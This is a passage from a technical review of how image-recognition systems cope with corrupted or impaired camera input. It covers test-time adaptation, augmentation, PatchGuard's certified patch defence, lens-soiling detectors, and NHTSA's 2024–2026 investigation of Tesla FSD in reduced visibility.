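Later methods try to make adaptation safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the model only on images whose predictions have low entropy, and SAR, which favors parameter values where small changes hardly affect the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), also a survey, notes that errors can accumulate when a model keeps learning from its own predictions. Yang and colleagues compared eight methods in a continual test at severity 5. Updating the statistics alone gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent 37.3%, SAR 37.8% and EATA 42.1%. Selecting which images to learn from helped, but even the best of the eight methods misclassified more than half of the test images.

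### Statistics from a partly corrupted image

Batch normalization uses the same mean and standard deviation at every position, so an update could fix the corrupted part of an image and harm the clean part. Take the edge filter again. Its outputs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 where the image is clean, and 22 and 8 where it is noisy. If noise covers half the image, the pooled mean is 16. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the spread between the two means:

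$$\sigma^2 = \frac{4^2+8^2}{2} + 6^2 = 76, \qquad \sigma \approx 8.7$$

| | Output | Stored values (10 and 4) | Pooled values (16 and 8.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, clean half | 6 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Edge of a door, clean half | 18 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wall, noisy half | 14 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Edge of a door, noisy half | 38 | 7 | 2.5 |

If the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as an edge, the stored values create a false edge on the noisy wall. The pooled values remove it, but they also remove the door in the clean half.

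This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and neither the tests of Tent nor Yang and colleagues' comparison can confirm or refute it, because ImageNet-C corrupts whole images. A simple experiment would apply Tent to Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' images with corrupted blocks and measure accuracy outside the blocks. Computing separate statistics for the clean and corrupted areas would avoid the problem, but the system would have to locate the dirt. Most vision transformers normalize each input patch separately, so pooled statistics wouldn't spread the damage in them.

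### Larger models and better training

Progress on ImageNet-C could come from better models or from training data that contain the same corruptions. Yang and colleagues' comparison helps separate these two explanations because it includes ImageNet networks and corruptions outside ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Depth-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
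| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Modern training, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimization, improved the same ResNet-50 by 10 points on ImageNet-C and by 13 on ImageNet-C-bar. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer convolutional network, gained at least another nine points on every set. None of the methods above that change only one part of training comes close to these gains, which don't shrink on less familiar corruptions.

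For web-trained models, EVA-G's lead over ResNet-50 on Li and colleagues' artificial distortions also suggests that some of the benefit of scale is general. Web-scale training may help less with dirt on a lens, because people seldom post photographs taken through a dirty lens.

### Training on damaged regions

Some augmentation methods change only part of each training image. Cutout blanks out a square, and CutMix replaces an area with a piece of another photograph. Averaged over four networks, both slightly lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 29.0% with ordinary training to 30.2% with Cutout and 30.3% with CutMix. Training with missing or replaced areas evidently doesn't help with corruption of the whole image.

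Gulshad and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They found that fine-tuning a large network on images with a big dot at a random place was among the three kinds of training that carried over best to other changes, along with elastic stretching and a wavy distortion. The two results may both be right, because Gulshad and colleagues used only mild changes and, for most of their tests, larger photographs than those in CIFAR-10.

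Adding noise to part of each training image improves robustness more than blanking part of it. Patch Uniform, which adds random noise to one region of each image, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 74.3 in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison. Error also fell on defocus blur (82 to 74) and JPEG compression (80 to 71), but stayed at 75 on fog. Error on clean images rose from 23.9% to 24.5%.

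Shah and Raj's method, R-Blur, imitates human vision, which is sharp only near the point a person is looking at. It adds noise to each image, picks a point, and makes the image blurrier and greyer with distance from that point. It does this in both training and use, and in use it combines the network's predictions for five points. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose from 33.6% to 39.0%, but accuracy on clean ones fell by almost 10 points. In a separate test of which parts of the method protect against attacks, the added noise mattered most, so the gain on natural corruptions may not come mainly from the uneven blur.

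None of these experiments tests the trained networks on a localized corruption. The closest evidence is from Uřičář and colleagues, whose segmentation model did much better on soiled images after training on similar ones. Their test images came from the same soiling generator as the training images, so the improvement might be smaller on real mud.

### Limiting how far a region can reach

PatchGuard defends against optimized patches with a convolutional network in which each feature can depend on only a small part of the image, whereas Smoothed Attention tries to limit a patch's influence on a transformer. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that each final feature of ResNet-50 covers 483 by 483 pixels, more than the whole input image, so one small patch can affect most of the features. Their main version uses BagNet-17, whose features each cover 17 by 17 pixels.

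An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 26 by 26 features, and each feature contributes evidence for every class. If a patch is $p$ pixels wide, the features it can reach lie in a square window of width

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $r$ is the width that one feature covers and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring features, here 8 pixels. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, can reach a window of 6 by 6, or 36 of the 676 features.

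For each class, PatchGuard finds the window with the most evidence, removes it and adds up the remaining evidence. If an attacker puts a lot of fake evidence for "cat" in one window, PatchGuard removes that window. If the attacker adds only a little, PatchGuard removes a clean window with at least as much evidence for "cat". Either way, the total for "cat" can't exceed the genuine cat evidence outside the patch.

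Suppose a photograph of a dog has 22 points of evidence for "dog" and 5 for "cat", and no window holds more than 7 of the dog points. The patch can destroy at most 7 dog points, and PatchGuard can remove at most 7 more. That leaves at least 8, which is more than 5, so no patch of this size can change the answer to "cat". If the same holds for every other class, the image is certified.

Xiang and colleagues certified 86.7% of images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 95.0% accuracy on clean images. On all 1,000 classes, they certified only 26.0%, and clean accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. The defence is fast, at 16.6 milliseconds per image compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50.

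The guarantee covers any content within a single region of limited size, anywhere in the image. It therefore applies to a small blurred spot as well as to an optimized patch, provided that one such region contains every changed pixel. The guarantee would not hold if faint blur around the spot or a second smear elsewhere fell outside that region.

This defence is little use against a large blurred area. With a square of 96 by 96 pixels, or 18% of the image, Xiang and colleagues could still certify 50.7% of the ten-class images. But a square covering a third of the image can affect a window of 19 by 19 features, and two such windows can contain 86% of the grid, which leaves little evidence to certify an answer. At 192 by 192 pixels, the window covers every feature, so the defence can do no better than chance.

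PatchGuard is also designed for a different failure. Its masking removes the unusually large fake evidence that optimized patches produce. Blur probably produces weak evidence, in which case removing the strongest window would discard a useful part of the image.

### Gains, costs and transfer

The gains below come from different networks and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each arrow points from the baseline result to the result with the method.

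| Method | Gain | Cost | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on half of the images | ImageNet-100-C accuracy 47.5% → 55.2% | Clean accuracy down 2.8 points | Strongest on noise, which is also in the test |
| AugMix | ImageNet-C mean corruption error 80.6 → 68.4, or 76.7 → 72.8 in a later test | Three versions of each training image | Similar gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
| Depth-aware augmentation | Error on After Effects images 6.50 → 4.94 | Needs measured or estimated depth | To another program's version of the same effect |
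| Adversarial training, small budget | CIFAR-10-C accuracy 74.6% → 83.4%; ImageNet-100-C 47.5% → 48.4% | About 1.6 times the training time | Worse in fog and low contrast |
| Tent | ImageNet-C error 49.9% → 44.0%, compared with new statistics alone | One gradient computation per image in use | Needs no list of corruptions, but can fail on large shifts; untested on localized ones |
| Modern training and a larger network | ImageNet-C mean corruption error 76.7 → 53.6 | More computation in training and use | Slightly larger gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
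| PatchGuard | 86.7% of ten-class images certified for a 2% region | Clean ImageNet accuracy 76.1% → 54.6% | Any content in one small region, but not large areas |

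## Can a system tell that its camera is impaired?

A car that detects mud on its camera can wash the lens, slow down or warn the driver. If it doesn't detect the mud, its planning software may treat the hidden part of the road as empty. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested three models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. They added simulated glare or lens dirt to street scenes with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the car's path, either over that road user or at the same height elsewhere in the image.

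Dirt elsewhere barely changed the plans. When the road user was hidden, one model slowed down, but the other two kept their speed or increased it. Engineers therefore can't count on a model to drive more cautiously by itself when something blocks the camera's view. Degradation detection is a separate function that checks the image for such problems.

### From a dirty image to a response

A detector can classify the whole image, each tile of a grid laid over it, or each pixel. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) uses two classes of soiling, which can appear in the same image. Opaque soiling hides the scene completely, while transparent soiling blurs or distorts it but lets some of its colours through.

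A single answer for the whole image is enough to start a lens washer, which in their system sprays warm water, or to turn off every function that uses the camera. With a map of the dirt, the system can keep using the clean part of the image and give less weight to whatever it detects in the dirty part. Uřičář and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had studied how convolutional networks behave when a lens is partly soiled. Lowering confidence only in the dirty part may not be enough, because in the later tests with corrupted blocks, convolutional networks also lost accuracy on the clean pixels.

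Carmakers can buy such detectors. Bajpayee's *DRIVE Labs* describes ClearSightNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA that marks blocked and partly impaired regions and computes the share of the image they cover. It takes about a millisecond per image. A car could use the result to keep automated driving from starting, to show the driver a message to clean the lens, or to give the camera's output less weight. The description gives no accuracy figures.

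### How accurate are soiling detectors?

SoilingNet's dataset has 76,448 images from the four cameras around a car, with dirt outlined by hand. On whole images, its network flagged fewer than 0.1% of clean images and missed fewer than 0.1% of soiled ones, but these results probably include images it had trained on. They cover 64,042 images, although the test set has only 15,291, and they include 29,354 clean images, exactly the number in the training and test sets combined.

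A harder test supports this doubt. When Uřičář and colleagues trained the network only on images from the front and rear cameras and tested it on all four cameras, it flagged 30% of the clean images as soiled. It had made almost no such errors on the front and rear cameras alone, so nearly all the errors must come from the side cameras. It would have flagged about 60% of the clean images from those cameras. A detector that works on one camera may therefore need new training data for another camera on the same car.

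The network did less well on tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. It found about 99% or more of the soiled tiles on every camera (recall), but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were actually soiled (precision). On the front camera, about four in ten flagged tiles were false alarms.

In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate the share of each class in a tile, rather than only pick the largest class. Suppose a tile is 47% clean, 35% covered by opaque mud and 18% covered by thinner dirt. A detector that picks the largest class would label it clean, although more than half of it is dirty. Estimating the shares is enough to decide whether to wash the lens, and takes about a tenth as long as labelling every pixel.

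They collected 105,987 images and divided each into a four-by-four grid of tiles. They also tested ordinary classification of the tiles. Each row of the results shows how the network classified tiles of one true class, in percent.

| True class | Clean | Transparent | Semitransparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Transparent | 1 | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Semitransparent | 1 | 12 | 70 | 17 |
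| Opaque | 1 | 2 | 9 | 89 |

The network chose the right class for 87.4% of tiles. In many of its errors, it only confused one kind of dirt with another, which hardly matters if the car washes the lens in either case. With all dirt treated as one class, the network missed 0.8% of the soiled tiles and flagged 9% of the clean ones. Blurry clouds can look like dirt and sun glare can look like an opaque patch, which explains some of the false alarms.

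Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, labelled every pixel instead of every tile. They used the 5,000 public images in WoodScape, the fisheye dataset with real dirt on the lens. The best of nine segmentation networks labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, and a larger version of it reached 94.5%. They conclude that labelling pixels works better than labelling tiles, because the tile-based TiledSoilingNet had an accuracy of 87.4%.

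This comparison is weak, partly because the two studies used different images. Beránek and colleagues also describe TiledSoilingNet's tiles as four by four pixels, but the whole image is actually divided into four rows of four tiles. A tile that large often contains several kinds of dirt but has only one correct label, so the task is different.

Their findings about the data are more useful. The public images come in sequences of seven or eight similar frames, and the official split puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by recognizing a pattern of dirt it has already seen. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps sequences together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with unclear ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones, together more than half of the collection. Removing the first two groups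 from the training data hardly changed accuracy. But they did not correct the test labels, so some of the remaining 6% of errors may be labeling errors.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

Even when a detector has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false, because lenses are clean most of the time. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes and its camera is impaired for 100 of them. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical detector that makes one decision a minute. The sensitive setting has about the same error rates as TiledSoilingNet had on tiles.

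| Setting | Impaired minutes caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (misses 1%, flags 9% of clean minutes) | 99 | 1 | 891 | 90% |
| Strict (misses 20%, flags 1% of clean minutes) | 80 | 20 | 99 | 55% |

The strict setting misses 19 more impaired minutes than the sensitive one but raises 792 fewer false alarms. The sensitive setting is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 42 times (792/19) as bad as a false alarm.

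How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does after an alarm. An unnecessary wash uses only some water, but 891 of them in 167 hours is more than five an hour, and Uřičář and colleagues want few false alarms because somebody has to refill the tank. An unnecessary warning makes the driver more likely to ignore the next one. Unnecessary braking can surprise the driver behind. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that regulators ended a four-year investigation because they had found little demonstrated hazard.

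Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system respond only after several alarms in a row. If each image had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.07%. But a cloud that looks like mud in one image will probably look like mud in the next, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting also delays the response, and a car on a highway travels about 30 metres every second.

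Another approach is to compare each image with an earlier clean one. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) does this for fixed surveillance cameras. The detector raises an alarm when fine texture disappears and the average brightness changes moderately. It doesn't update its reference during an alarm, so that images from a covered lens don't gradually become the reference.

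In one simulated test, the detector found 92.5% of the problems with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. On real video, it found 66.7% of the covered-lens cases it was designed to detect and 1.6% of the others. It wasn't designed to detect slight obstruction of part of the view, so it would probably miss a thin smear of grease. It also raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video, but that is a short test. A detector that averages one false alarm every three hours would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

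Guo and Song adapt the idea to a moving car. Their method flags a small block of the image if its texture falls below 35% of its level in the last clean image, or if much of the block becomes overexposed. If the method flags more than a quarter of the image, it gives the planner the whole last clean image instead. This reduced collisions in their tests, where the clean image was two seconds old. But mud can stay on a lens for an hour, and by then the last clean image no longer shows the road the car is on.

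### Warning before the car misses something

A detector of dirt need not predict whether the dirt will cause an error. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tries to estimate that risk with a health score for the camera. A network estimates the severity $s_i$ of 12 kinds of degradation, each from 0 to 1, and combines them as

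$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1-s_i)^{a_i}$$

where a larger exponent $a_i$ marks a more dangerous kind. Something covering the lens has an exponent of 1.84 and JPEG compression 0.76. At a severity of 0.25, compression alone gives a score of 0.80, and a covered lens gives 0.59. Aher treats scores below 0.9 as degraded, which might mean leaving more distance to the car ahead, and scores below 0.6 as critical, which might mean handing control to the driver or stopping safely.

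Aher tested the score on driving images with simulated damage of increasing severity. Seven kinds of damage eventually reduced an object detector's average precision by a fifth. For these, the score fell below 0.8 before that point, by 0.47 severity units on average. The detector's own confidence gave no early warning. The monitor also raised a warning for the other five kinds, which never reduced average precision that much, so an engineer who wants a warning only when detection is about to fail would consider those false alarms.

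The warning's lead is also measured in severity rather than time. Fog may thicken slowly enough for an early warning to help, but a splash of mud can cover a lens between one image and the next. For simulated dirt on the lens, the score was only weakly correlated with the detector's performance (0.25), since the dirt often did not cover the objects. On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor recognized the weather with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 84.2%. Aher had no real measurements of camera health to check the score against.

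### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The best-documented questions about whether cars on public roads can detect degraded camera input concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD on October 17, 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

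On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that this step is required before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists about 3.2 million vehicles, nine crashes and still one death. The agency also planned to analyze six more recent incidents that might be related.

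When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system. NHTSA is concerned that this system fails to detect glare and airborne obscurants, such as dust, or to warn the driver properly. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

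A car with radar can also catch such a failure by comparing camera and radar data. If the radar detects a vehicle that the camera doesn't, one of them is wrong. A camera-only car has to detect the failure from the image itself, or from other cameras that may be facing the same glare.

Tesla started work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

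### The information request and Tesla's position

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on July 2, 2026, with answers due by August 12. Several concern the balance between misses and false alarms. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the system, the thresholds that trigger an alert, and how long the system takes to recognize a problem and then to alert the driver. Another request covers changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether they led to more misses.

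In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Without the chime, false alerts are less annoying, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen is more likely to miss a real one. NHTSA asks for Tesla's reasons for the changes and any tests of their effect on safety. It also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

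Tesla publicly maintains that cameras are enough. In the summary closing the first stage of its investigation, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare. This presumably means using the sensor's measurements before ordinary image processing. Doing so could recover detail that processing would clip to white, but not light that dust or fog has kept from reaching the camera.

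The information request also quotes public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. When somebody wrote that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also written that FSD can drive in a whiteout. But a footnote on its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

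As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a further step, such as a recall or the end of the investigation.

### What can nine crashes establish?

The crashes show that FSD can warn drivers too late or not at all in conditions that NHTSA calls common. NHTSA has not found that FSD has a safety defect. Its documents describe an "alleged defect", and an engineering analysis is meant to determine whether there is one.

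The case also concerns conditions that the car cannot clear, rather than dirty lenses. NHTSA's information request excludes rain that wipers can remove, for example. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor problems, lists airborne dust, dirt on the sensor's protective window and strong sunlight as three separate faults. Washing a lens doesn't help against fog or a low sun, so the car has to slow down or hand over control. A false alarm is then more disruptive than one that only wastes washing water. NHTSA does ask about a December 2024 update to camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views, but none of the listed causes is a soiled lens.

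The crashes also don't give a failure rate. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system warned drivers in time. Nine failures could be an alarming record or a very good one, depending on how often the cars met glare or dust. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't account for that, or for how much each car used FSD. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

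NHTSA has asked for the missing figures, including the miles driven each month with FSD on, but Tesla can ask to keep its answers confidential. Redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn from crash reports, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.
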